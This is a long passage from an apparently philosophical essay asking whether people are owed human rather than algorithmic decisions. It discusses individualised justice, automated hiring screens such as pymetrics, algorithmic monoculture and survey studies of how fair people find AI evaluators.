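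An audit of 10,000 decisions might show that a model is accurate and treats men and women alike, which is valuable to the public. But the applicant wants to know whether the model confused her with somebody else, and judging the system by its outcomes would not show that.

### People are opaque too

As Volokh emphasised, human judges often do not know why they reached a decision. Some philosophers conclude that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in two kinds of situations.

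Several practical reasons support such a standard. Rubel and colleagues point out that we have some intuitive sense of how people go wrong, for example through groupthink or motivated reasoning. By contrast, people tend to trust mathematical models too much and hesitate to criticise what they don't understand, and the law often lets companies keep their models secret. A model can also repeat the same strange mistake across 40,000 applicants, while a manager with a strange prejudice sees only a few hundred. Vredenburgh adds that explaining an algorithm often takes fewer resources than explaining a human decision, so it is reasonable to ask for more explanation of algorithms.

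These are good reasons to examine machines more closely, but they do not show that a person must decide. They also depend on circumstances that can change. A court that tests its model thoroughly may come to know more about why the model produces a given result than about why its judges decide as they do. Someone who objects to the model because it is opaque should then prefer it to a judge, and if he still prefers the judge, his objection was not about opacity.

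### Judged as one of a group

Loomis also complained that the court had sentenced him as a member of a high-risk group instead of as an individual. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that a sentence based only on a COMPAS score would violate his right to an individualised sentence, but it upheld his because the judge had also considered facts specific to him. Like Loomis, participants in the interview study *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* worried about generalisation.

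The complaint accurately describes how such tools work. A risk score shows how often people in a database who resemble the defendant went on to reoffend. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, calls this actuarial inference and points out that improving the tools would not remove it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that judges' growing use of predictive algorithms is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

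It is harder to say what treating someone as an individual requires. It can't mean never judging people by their group. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a supermarket and looks for help from someone in uniform. She cares only that this person seems to be an employee, but she wrongs nobody. It also doesn't mean never treating people as numbers, since anonymous marking treats students as numbers to make exams fairer.

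Using more detail about each person is not the answer either. An algorithm that uses 300 facts tailors its results more closely than a judge who divides offenders into five categories. Jorgensen notes that personalised treatment can also be worse, and can conflict with applying the law equally to everyone.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains why extra detail does not satisfy the complaint. Computer scientists call a model individually fair if it gives similar people similar results. But someone has to define which similarities count, and everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result, so the model still generalises about groups, though smaller ones. Binns uses "individual justice" to mean assessing each case on its own merits, which may require new kinds of information and reasoning. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*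 (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal.

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson instead interprets the demand as one for recognition respect, here meaning respect for the fact that each person is an individual. It does not forbid generalising from evidence about other people. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) specifies that decision makers must take due account of what a person's "self-defining choices" reveal. Suppose a man whose brothers are all in prison has spent six years training as a nurse. A parole system that counts his brothers' imprisonment against him and ignores his training does not respect his individuality, even if its predictions are good on average.

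On Eidelson's account, a machine might treat the man as an individual if it gave proper weight to his training, while a parole board that judged him only by his surname would not. But the account may not cover everything people have in mind. Beeghly thinks it avoids absurd results in cases like the lost child's but doesn't explain all wrongful stereotyping.

### A hundred applicants with the same record

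The difference between Binns and Eidelson matters most when two people look identical on paper. Suppose 100 applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs have the same qualifications, years of experience and test score. If the company hired them all, 70 would do well and 30 would not, but nothing in the records shows which. The model gives each applicant a 70 percent chance of doing well.

A manager who sees only those records has the same evidence, so she has no basis for a different estimate. If she predicts that all 100 applicants would do well, she will be correct on 70 of them. She might feel that this fails to treat them as individuals, and try to pick out the 70 good ones by instinct. But if her instinct is no better than chance, we would expect only 49 of the 70 she picks to do well, and only 9 of the 30 she rejects to be people who would have done badly. She would then be correct on 58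 applicants instead of 70, so trying to treat them as individuals would make her less accurate without helping her know any of them better.

Suppose 20 of the applicants have run a night shift, which the form does not ask about, and 18 of these 20 would do well.

| Group | Applicants | Would do well | Chance of doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the same record | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Has run a night shift | 20 | 18 | 90% |
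| Has not run a night shift | 80 | 52 | 65% |

With a cut-off of 75 percent, the company would reject all 100 applicants based on the form alone, but it would accept 20 of them if it also knew about the night shifts. An applicant who has run a night shift can therefore reasonably complain that the company ignored something important about her. But adding that fact would change the model's estimate as much as the manager's. The manager would also be generalising, because she knows only from experience with other people that night shifts are relevant.

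Some facts are too unusual for there to be statistics on similar cases. Suppose an applicant's rating is low because of a bad reference, and a court has since found that the manager who wrote it made up complaints about staff who reported accidents. The reference should clearly now count for little, even without statistics. A scoring model with a field for references would keep using the low rating because it has no field for the court's finding. A hiring manager who heard about the judgment could take it into account, but so could a language model if the company let it read the judgment.

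### Who can add a fact

It therefore matters which facts can enter a decision and who can add them. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives the example of someone whose application would look different if it showed that she was a student. If the system doesn't request that information, she has no way to provide it, because the system can process only the kinds of data it was built to receive. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that this changes the nature of the decision.

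That is a serious objection to fixed forms, which human clerks also use, but it applies less to a system that can read a letter or ask a follow-up question. Even then, taking in a new fact is not enough if the organisation refuses to act on it. Houston's school district, which evaluated teachers with a system called EVAAS, would not correct mistakes in individual scores. Rubel and colleagues quote its explanation that it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report. A teacher could have proved an error to a human official and still not had her score changed.

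Binns identifies two problems with giving people a human reviewer: how to combine individual justice with consistency, and what to do if some people get more human attention than others. The first arises when the manager counts one applicant's night shifts in her favour, because the other 19 who have run night shifts can ask for the same treatment. The company must then either adopt a new general rule or treat like cases differently.

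The second problem can be large. Suppose a company rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them ask for a review, and 20 of those succeed. If only one in ten of the 950 who didn't ask had an equally good case, 95 people who deserved to succeed would stay rejected. People with time, confidence or a lawyer in the family are likely to ask more often. Vredenburgh's free experts would help, and so would asking every applicant whether the form had missed anything.

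These problems suggest that individual justice is too demanding if it means judging each case without comparing it to any other. No human judge does that, and probably no one could, because learning from experience involves comparison. A more reasonable demand is that nobody fix in advance a complete list of the facts that can count. Human decision makers can meet this demand if they have enough time and discretion. A machine that can follow an unexpected argument might also meet it, but one that accepts only the answers on a form cannot.

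### What a probability says about one person

People sometimes make the stronger complaint that a probability describes a group and gives no information about any individual in it. This is partly true. An applicant who has run a night shift belongs both to a group in which 70 percent would do well and to one in which 90 percent would. Both figures are correct, so neither is a fact about her in the way her height is, and she herself will either do well or not.

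The figures can still be evidence about her. Suppose a patient must choose between two operations, one that 95 in 100 similar patients survive and one that 60 in 100 survive. If he knows nothing else, he would be foolish to ignore these numbers on the grounds that he is an individual. Rejecting such evidence would also rule out most human judgment. A manager who hires someone because of an excellent reference, for example, relies on how people with excellent references usually turn out.

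A probability can be a poor basis for harming someone. Jorgensen discusses the view that the evidence must be resilient, meaning that further information would be unlikely to change the conclusion. If a five-minute phone call could move an applicant's chances from 70 percent to 40 or 90, the estimate is not resilient, and the more a decision could harm her, the stronger the case for making the call. But an organisation can build this duty to look for more evidence into an automated process, for example by having the system postpone a decision whenever one missing fact might reverse it.

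Some decisions are also about what a person has done, so predictions are the wrong kind of evidence. Charles Shonubi was convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips. To estimate the total, the trial court multiplied the amount found on him by eight. The appeals court rejected that estimate, and the prosecution tried again with figures for other smugglers arrested at the same airport. The appeals court rejected this too, because the analysis was about drug trafficking in general and not about him specifically. A person should not serve extra years for what other smugglers carried. But human lawyers and judges reasoned this way about Shonubi, so requiring a human decision-maker would not have protected him.

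Jorgensen's own interpretation of the right to be treated as an individual explains this without requiring a human judge. On this view, people have a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, so the wrongdoing of some does not justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. Authorities may base predictions only on facts that people can control and know are being used. Any extra burden that people cannot avoid must be outweighed by benefits to those same people. COMPAS fails the requirement of control because its questionnaire asks how old defendants were when their parents separated, but a human judge who held a defendant's childhood against him would fail it too.

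### Where a person is still needed

A well-designed machine could therefore meet many of these demands. It could process the whole application, exclude inadmissible evidence, request missing facts, and show the applicant what would have changed the result. Most of the remaining demands concern the organisation that uses the machine.

Somebody has to defend the rules to the people who live under them. A model could draft the defence, but the company chose the cut-off and has to answer for it. Rubel and colleagues warn of "agency laundering", in which an organisation obscures its own authority by presenting a decision as the work of something neutral and reliable. They think Houston did this when it praised the rigour of EVAAS, even though the scores partly reflected things the teachers were not responsible for.

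Unforeseen facts can also raise questions that prediction cannot answer. Suppose an applicant's work was poor for two years while she cared for her dying mother. A model might correctly estimate how well she would do now. But if she would be slightly less productive than another candidate because of the training she missed, the company still has to decide whether to make allowances for that. A model could predict the company's answer from its past decisions, but if the company has never considered the question, the prediction does not show that anyone has accepted that answer. Once someone with authority has decided, a machine can apply the decision to the next such applicant.

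The reason for involving a person here is that she can commit the company to a new standard, even if she is no wiser than the model. This reason supports an applicant's claim to reach someone with that authority when a case raises a question the rules leave open. That claim is narrower than a claim to have a person judge every application, and a company does not satisfy it by providing a polite employee on the phone who has no power to change anything.

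## Hiring: what is lost when no person chooses the employee

Employers have automated mainly the early stages of hiring, where they reject most applicants. A rejected applicant is therefore unlikely to have reached anyone who could make an exception for her. Whether that wrongs her depends partly on which hiring tasks machines now do.

### What machines do at each stage

Hiring usually has four stages. An employer finds candidates, screens them, interviews the most promising and selects one. At the first stage, software searches for suitable people and shows job advertisements to some of them but not to others.

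Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. They mainly used automated tools to screen applicants before any contact with a person. The tools scored CVs and application forms, assessed how people played behavioural games, and rated answers to interview questions. Some employers also asked yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. In its *Key findings*, the ICO does not count the result of such a question as a decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule, as a pension office does with an age limit.

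Bommasani, Bana and colleagues describe one screening product, pymetrics, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Between 2018 and 2022, pymetrics declined to recommend about 42 percent of applications, and employers typically rejected these without a person considering them.

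Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software. Fifty-two percent of employers already used structured AI interviews, and another 21 percent planned to within a year. One reason is that applicants use AI too, so employers receive more applications than their staff can read. People still make most final selections, but few applicants get that far. Greenhouse says only three applications in 100 lead to a conversation. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure and reports that AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications.

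An employer can have a machine interview applicants and a person decide whom to hire, or the reverse. One applicant might talk to a bot before a recruiter reads the transcript and decides. Another might talk to a manager whose company then feeds the transcript into a model and automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review the AI's scores before anyone advances or is rejected, which would make most AI interviews like the first case, as long as the recruiter does more than approve the scores.

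The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making some decisions by machine alone, and that some may have wrongly thought their tools only supported recruiters. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 posts and software ranks them. A recruiter who reads only the top 400 chooses among them, but the software alone has rejected the other 9,600.

Some of these products are also very inaccurate. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Selinger 2024) describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested an AI interview system by applying for an invented office job. Her first answers scored an 83 percent match. When she instead read a Wikipedia entry aloud in German, she still scored 73 percent. Anyone rejected by such a system can object that it is inaccurate, so the harder question is about systems that work.

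### Removing the human presence

In 2019 the HR Research Institute surveyed 484 human resources professionals about AI in hiring. They cited "dehumanization of the recruitment process" more often than any other ethical worry, including bias. The institute said little about what this meant, and Fritts and Cabrera try to work it out in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem* (2021).

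They distinguish two meanings of "dehumanisation". Scholars who study atrocities use the word for regarding people as subhuman, which is always wrong. Nobody supposes that a recruiter who buys screening software thinks of applicants that way. The other meaning is removing the human presence from an activity, as a robot vacuum cleaner does with housework. This is often harmless, so someone who objects to it in hiring has to say what makes hiring different.

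Fritts and Cabrera's answer is about the relationship between employers and employees, which they extend to applicants:

1. This is a genuine social relationship with its own norms, and companies have obligations to the people in it as well as to shareholders.
2. In human relationships, people value one another in complex ways that nobody can fully spell out.
3. A hiring algorithm replaces this with artificial values, which somebody else has supplied and which are clearer than human values ever are.
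4. So the algorithm takes something characteristic of human relationships out of this one, which is a reason against using it, though not a decisive one.

The idea of artificial values comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who applied it to Twitter. People want many things from a conversation and often can't say how much each matters to them. Twitter gives them counts of likes and followers, and they start trying to raise those instead.

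Fritts and Cabrera imagine a ballet dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. While waiting, she learns that the judges are about to go home and that an algorithm will assess her instead. It will use film of her dancing and millions of other data points, including whether her relatives have struggled with addiction or obesity. She is heartbroken. She may think she has less chance with a machine, because she knows how to communicate with people. If she gets the job, the victory may feel hollow, because her dancing did not move anyone.

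Several things would upset her whatever values the algorithm had. She expected human judges, the earlier dancers had them, and the company should not be considering her relatives' weight. Suppose instead that the company announces months ahead that software will assess everyone, using only film of their dancing. Her disappointment would still make sense, because the point of ballet is to move an audience, and the judges are a small sample of the public she wants to dance for. Fritts and Cabrera think that ordinary jobs differ from hers only in degree, but the difference seems large, since someone applying to be a warehouse supervisor does not usually hope to move anyone with her application.

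Artificial values are also probably not unique to machines. The philosopher Selinger served on a university hiring committee that had to ask every candidate the same approved questions. The committee had to ask about teaching even if the candidate had already discussed it. He felt that the rules required him to "merely mimic a robot". Conversely, a large neural network may weigh grace against strength in a way that nobody can state, so its values lack the clarity that makes artificial values suspicious. Its values still come from someone else, but so do those of a recruiter who applies the company's criteria.

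Even if the argument succeeds, it does not clearly show that the company wrongs the people it rejects. The hollow victory is a loss to the dancer who gets the job, and a worse relationship with the employer is a loss to people who are hired. A rejected applicant may have no relationship with the company beyond submitting a form and receiving a refusal. Fritts and Cabrera say that removing the human presence is "ethically suspect", which is weaker than saying that it breaks a duty to the applicant.

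They also admit that human judges can be worse for the dancer, because the capacity to be moved by people also makes judges open to prejudice. If every judge had recently had a bad experience with someone who looked like her, the same performance might not have moved them.

### Choosing the people one works with

*Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi 2024) collects evidence that interviews are a poor way to find out who will do a job well, though employers usually defend them on that ground. Decisions based on interviews account for at most 10 percent of the variation in how people later perform. One study compared 24 applicants whom Yale's medical school had accepted after an interview but who went elsewhere with 27 students at the same schools whom Yale had interviewed and rejected. Yale's decisions bore no significant relation to how the students did. In a 1947 study, predictions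 that combined test scores with an interview were 30 percent worse than predictions from the test scores alone. A simple formula that adds up weighted facts about education, experience and past performance often predicts better than an interviewer does, partly because it is more consistent.

If prediction were the only purpose of interviews, employers should probably give them up. Bhargava and Assadi reply that a choice can be valuable apart from its results. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who distinguishes three kinds of value a choice can have. A choice has instrumental value if it makes a good result more likely. A buyer who picks the colour of her own car is more likely to end up with one she likes. A choice has representative value if the result means something different because of who chose it. People want to choose a present for their partner themselves, even if an algorithm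 would find a better one. A choice has symbolic value if being allowed to make it reflects a person's standing. An adult whose sleep specialist dictates his bedtime has reason to feel demeaned, even if he sleeps better.

On this view, managers express their own judgement by choosing their colleagues. Taking away their say also lowers their standing if people in their position normally have one. Bhargava and Assadi conclude that there is a pro tanto moral reason for people to keep making hiring decisions, however well algorithms come to predict performance. They accept that other reasons can outweigh it, for example when an airline is choosing pilots.

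This value belongs first to the people who choose. If the managers would rather spend their time on something else, they can give it up, and a rejected applicant is in no position to insist that they express themselves. The argument also applies when people outside the company make the choice. Bhargava and Assadi accept that a company loses the same value by simply deferring to a recruitment firm as by deferring to an algorithm. Even if a headhunter had a long and sympathetic conversation with the applicant, the company would still not have chosen for itself.

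Some of the value of having people choose can go to the applicant who gets the job, because she knows that her future colleagues wanted her. It may be worse for a rejected applicant, who knows that people met her and did not want her. Some applicants might prefer to be rejected by a machine, and experiments can test whether they do.

Applicants also choose their employers. At an interview, a candidate can see whether the manager interrupts people and how the staff talk to one another. Bhargava and Assadi point out that hiring by algorithm leaves candidates knowing less about employers and so deepens an existing imbalance. After half an hour with a bot, an applicant may have learned nothing about anyone who works at the company, while the company has learned a good deal about her. But the company could remedy this by letting anyone who gets an offer meet the team before deciding whether to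 accept, and applicants who get no offer have no such decision to make.

Fritts and Cabrera would consider limiting algorithms to screening, and Bhargava and Assadi similarly suggest that an algorithm could screen applicants before a member of the organisation makes the final decision. This compromise preserves much of the managers' choice, but if only three applications in 100 lead to a conversation, it does nothing for the other 97. Bhargava and Assadi leave what companies owe to candidates for future research.

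### The same mistake everywhere

A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere, which matters to Creel and Hellman's argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They first concede that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does not wrong the others. Rejecting them because of their race would be wrong, and ignoring criteria that the employer has announced may be wrong. But a criterion is arbitrary when it serves the employer's own aims badly, and it is hard to see why employers would owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently.

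An arbitrary hiring criterion is more objectionable when many employers use it. An applicant rejected because of one manager's quirk can try another manager with different quirks, but if a thousand managers all use the same system, she meets the same quirk everywhere. Exclusion from most of the jobs in a field damages a person's life so much that it needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion does not provide one.

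Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same five warehouse companies, and each company wrongly screens out 20 percent of them. In one region, five managers do the screening and make unrelated mistakes, while in another, the companies share a model. The table shows how many people in each region we would expect to be wrongly rejected zero to five times.

| Wrongful rejections | Five managers with unrelated mistakes | One shared model |
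|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 800 |
| 1 | 410 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 0 |
| 3 | 51 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 200 |

Every company is equally accurate in both regions. When the mistakes are unrelated, a qualified applicant's chance of five wrongful rejections is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is rejected by every company. With the shared model, 200 people are rejected by every company. The other 800 are better off with it, since they are never wrongly rejected.

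Real systems fall between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation every time, more than expected by chance. Some employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by another, but people also failed repeatedly with different models. In a simulation where everyone applied for every position, each applicant passed at least one model. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

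Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that getting past a screening system is not the same as getting a job. If the five warehouse companies have 500 vacancies, 500 of the 1,000 applicants will go without, however the companies screen them. A shared algorithm affects which applicants go without, but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing the screen does much for someone who doesn't get the job, especially if she never finds out that she passed.

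Creel has argued in later work that the excluded could reasonably reject a shared system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of just moving it to other people. If the number of jobs is fixed, any alternative may only move it. But this objection is most convincing for a single round of hiring. People look for work many times, and if employers' mistakes are always the same, the same people bear them each time, whereas varied mistakes would spread the harm. Even if unemployment is no higher in any given year, it is probably worse for one person to be out of work for twenty years than for twenty people to be out of work for one year each.

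This objection is to uniformity rather than to machines, since human recruiters can also all apply the same standard. If every employer in a town refused to hire Catholics, a Catholic could not get a job there even though a person made each decision.

Creel and Hellman's remedy does not require people either. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are clearly the best. One model selects all of the ten except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. Since the models are equally accurate, an employer loses nothing by choosing between them at random for each decision, and Alice and Juan both get a chance. Creel and Hellman also consider having a person check a sample of the results, but they point out that this adds a second method of classification, which could just as well be another machine.

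However, using different machines may not create enough variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of the applicants got no interview. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. The simulation did not account for the possibility that some of these applicants were unsuitable for all of the jobs.

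Human recruiters might be a better source of variety. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that the companies in that study also differed widely in how much they discriminated against black applicants. Someone who met discrimination at one company might therefore have escaped it at another, which would be harder if all the companies used similar models. But the applicants were fictitious, and real ones differ in ways that most employers care about, so human decisions about real applicants are probably less independent. An applicant who wants variety also has a reason to prefer a mixture of methods across the labour market to a human reader for every application.

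### Is inconsistency a second chance?

People usually complain when human decision makers disagree. Van Oosterum's chapter on the ethics of automation (2025), in *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses what Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors call noise, or unwanted variation in judgement. A biased archer hits the same corner of the target every time, while a noisy one hits all over it. In a notorious example, one asylum judge admitted 88 percent of applicants and another admitted 5 percent, although the cases were alike in the relevant respects. A refugee refused by the second judge would not be comforted to know that he had had a chance of getting the first.

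Van Oosterum thinks hiring is often different, and uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between neat and messy cases to explain why. Neat cases have one right answer, while messy cases have several. A tired doctor who overlooks a tumour has got a neat case wrong. In hiring, though, a company might reasonably want someone who works fast or someone who gets on well with colleagues, and two interviewers who weigh these differently need not be making a mistake. They may also learn from each other by arguing about it. Giving every interviewer the same weights would end the disagreement without making anyone's judgement more correct.

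This argument defends only some of the variation in managers' decisions. If one manager values experience and another values promise, an inexperienced applicant has a real second chance with the second manager, who may see merits that the first discounted. If a manager rejects her because he missed lunch, he has simply made a mistake. His moods may spread bad luck among applicants, but tossing a coin would do that too.

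An applicant may also want a second chance with the same decision maker. Pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them if they applied for another position within 330 days. Suppose a woman played badly because her baby had kept her awake all night. Her results would count against her for most of a year, whereas a manager who interviewed her three months later would meet her when she was rested. But pymetrics could have solved this by letting her play again, so she doesn't need a human judge to get a fresh assessment.

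### A claim to be considered

The warehouse applicant has no claim to the job, since the company may give it to someone better or decide not to fill it. She may still have a claim about how the company decides. A poet who enters a competition has no claim to the prize, but she can demand that the judges read her poem. If the organisers throw away half the envelopes unopened, they wrong the poets who sent them, including those who would have lost anyway.

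The poet has a claim because of the invitation. Creel and Hellman accept that employers can bind themselves in this way by making promises, though they are unsure how far applicants' reliance on an employer's announcement is enough. Reliance seems important when an employer asks for a lot of work. If a company asks for a two-page letter, people will spend an evening writing it. If its software then processes only their job titles, the company has wasted their evening and misled them about what would count.

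AI interviews make this problem worse. A half-hour interview with a manager takes half an hour of her time too, so she has a reason not to interview people she is unlikely to hire. A company can put 10,000 people through a half-hour AI interview for 100 posts, using 5,000 hours of their time and hardly any of its staff's. The company owes each of them an assessment in which their answers could affect the decision.

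It is harder to show that a person must make the assessment. If the organisers of the poetry competition had announced that software would pick the winner, the poet could have decided not to enter. Similarly, a company that advertises that its team reads every application owes each applicant a human reader, but a company that openly uses a model for screening has made no such promise. Many employers do neither. The ICO found that employers often gave applicants only general information about their tools, and that many employers did not realise they were automating decisions.

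Telling applicants that a model is used does not settle the matter, because someone who needs work cannot turn down every employer that uses one. The fewer alternatives she has, the less her agreement means. This strengthens her claim to a careful assessment and a way of correcting mistakes, but it does not show that a person must read every application. At ten minutes each, 10,000 applications would take one recruiter 1,667 hours, most of a year's work, and by late afternoon the recruiter might give them no more attention than the parole board gave its files.

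The case for involving a person is stronger near the end of the process. By then an applicant may have given up several days and may have to decide whether to leave a secure job. The company is asking her to spend years working for a manager, and it would be unreasonable not to let her meet him first. But this gives her a claim only to a meeting. The manager might answer her questions honestly for an hour and still leave the choice between her and the other finalist to the model.

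## How people react to being evaluated by a machine

People in one study thought a hiring process was less fair when an algorithm screened the CVs than when a hiring manager did, whether they were shortlisted or rejected. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, asked 272 people online to imagine applying for a job and getting an email that said whether they had made the shortlist. The participants then learned whether a manager or an algorithm had screened the CVs, and rated the fairness of the process from 0 to 10. Participants whom the algorithm shortlisted gave it 5.11 on average, while those whom a manager shortlisted gave it 7.30. Participants shortlisted by the algorithm did not rate the process significantly higher than those rejected by a manager.

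The participants in this study did not think a machine's refusal was fairer than a person's. The study does not rule out that it hurts less, because the question was about fairness and nobody lost a real job.

### Imagined applications and remembered interviews

In 2018, Binns and colleagues interviewed people about imagined decisions. Participants called algorithmic decisions impersonal and objected to having no chance to negotiate. Interviews like these show what bothers people, but they don't measure how much less it would bother them if a human had made the same decision.

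Lavanchy and colleagues' other three studies also used imagined applications, and measured the difference in perceived fairness. In the first, 249 people gave an average fairness rating of 7.95 when a manager screened the CVs, 4.97 when an algorithm assisted the manager, and 3.79 when the algorithm worked alone. In the third, 282 people gave the manager 7.24 and the algorithm 3.48. They doubted that an algorithm would recognise what was unique about them, and this doubt accounted for 48 percent of the gap by one statistical method and 31 percent by a more cautious one. In the fourth, some of the 270 participants read that the screener could understand "the meaning and nuances of a resume". This description narrowed the gap by about a point, partly because it made the human manager seem less fair, but the narrowing fell just short of statistical significance.

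More than a third of the people recruited for these studies failed attention checks, though the main results held when the researchers added them back. A bigger problem is that participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that applicants may picture simple software that scans for keywords. One participant, whom the algorithm had rejected, worried that a program "might not pick up on something on my resume", and a better program would answer that complaint. It would not answer the complaint of another participant, whom the algorithm had shortlisted but who felt that the emotion put into the application was wasted on a computer.

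In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked Americans about respect as well as bias. In two of the four studies, participants had actually been through a job interview. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, with higher meaning more respectful or less biased.

| Participants | Situation | Respect: AI | Respect: human | Lack of bias: AI | Lack of bias: human |
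|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | Real interview, with either an AI or a human on Zoom | 3.91 | 4.61 | 3.88 | 4.39 |
| 195 | Real hiring process with both, recalling one of them | 3.80 | 4.30 | 3.68 | 3.96 |
| 403 | Imagined performance review at a bank | 2.59 | 3.53 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| 198 | Imagined performance review at an insurer | 3.04 | 3.49 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

The first study compares people who applied for different jobs. Those who got an offer felt more respected, but the paper's text and its table of correlations are inconsistent about whether applicants evaluated by AI or by humans got more offers. The gap in respect between the two groups remained after Chun and colleagues adjusted for offers, pay and other differences. The second study is more convincing because everyone in it had been evaluated by both humans and AI and was randomly assigned which to recall. People who recalled an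 AI evaluator felt less respected than those who recalled a human, but they still gave it nearly 4 out of 5, so on the whole they do not seem to have felt insulted.

Across the four studies, the AI's effect on respect was about twice its effect on perceived bias. The gap in respect also remained when Chun and colleagues controlled for perceived bias, whereas the gap in perceived bias disappeared or reversed when they controlled for respect. They explain that people think an AI does not consider their individual characteristics. In the last study, the AI scored 0.45 points lower on respect, and this belief accounted for 0.32 of those points. But participants rated both the belief and respect in one sitting, so some may have said that the AI ignored their characteristics because they already felt slighted.

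These results suggest that people who complain about respect are not just restating a complaint about bias. They could still be complaining about accuracy, which Chun and colleagues did not measure, because someone who thinks an evaluator has overlooked half of what she did last year will probably also expect it to misjudge her.

*Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* links algorithmic evaluation to lower job satisfaction, mainly through a feeling that the organisation dehumanises its staff and much less through workload. This fits the worry about dehumanisation that HR professionals reported, but the finding is a correlation, and employees who are already unhappy may be quicker to notice the algorithms.

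### Robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tried to remove doubts about accuracy by describing both the human and the algorithmic decision-makers as highly competent. Their participants read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a damaged camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decided his case, and he lost in every version. In some versions he had a hearing, and when the algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In some versions it was also possible to work out how much each factor had mattered to the decision.

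In the first experiment, 1,710 American participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, with 5,086 participants and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. In this experiment, a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30, and neither effect clearly differed between human and algorithm. If these effects simply add up, an algorithm that offers both would be rated about as fair as a human judge who offers neither.

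| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, not interpretable | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hearing only | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Interpretable only | +0.30 | −0.28 |
| Hearing and interpretable | +0.58 | 0 |

An algorithm that offers a hearing and an interpretable decision therefore seems about as fair as a human judge who offers neither, but a human judge who offers both still scores 0.58 points higher. Offering both might close the gap where an algorithm replaces a tribunal that decides on paper without explanation, but not where it replaces a court that already hears people and explains its decisions.

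The gap was 0.35 for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but these differences were too uncertain to establish a trend. If people minded automation only when liberty was at stake, the gap should have been much smaller for the refund than for the sentence.

When Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia explored the reasons for the gap, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of it than beliefs about whether the judge understood John or let him have his say. Participants apparently did not accept that the algorithm was as good as the human, although the text praised both. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people object to an algorithm they believe to be as accurate as a human.

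*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) examined the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges in two experiments with 7,651 participants, covering sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some participants assessed a human judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. Adding the human eliminated the gap overall, even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate.

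In Lavanchy and colleagues' first study, by contrast, a manager assisted by an algorithm still scored three points below a manager working alone. The assisted manager chose from a list the algorithm had drawn up, so applicants could expect the algorithm to drop them before a person saw their names, whereas a judge who receives a recommendation still has every case in front of her.

### Seventy thousand real applications

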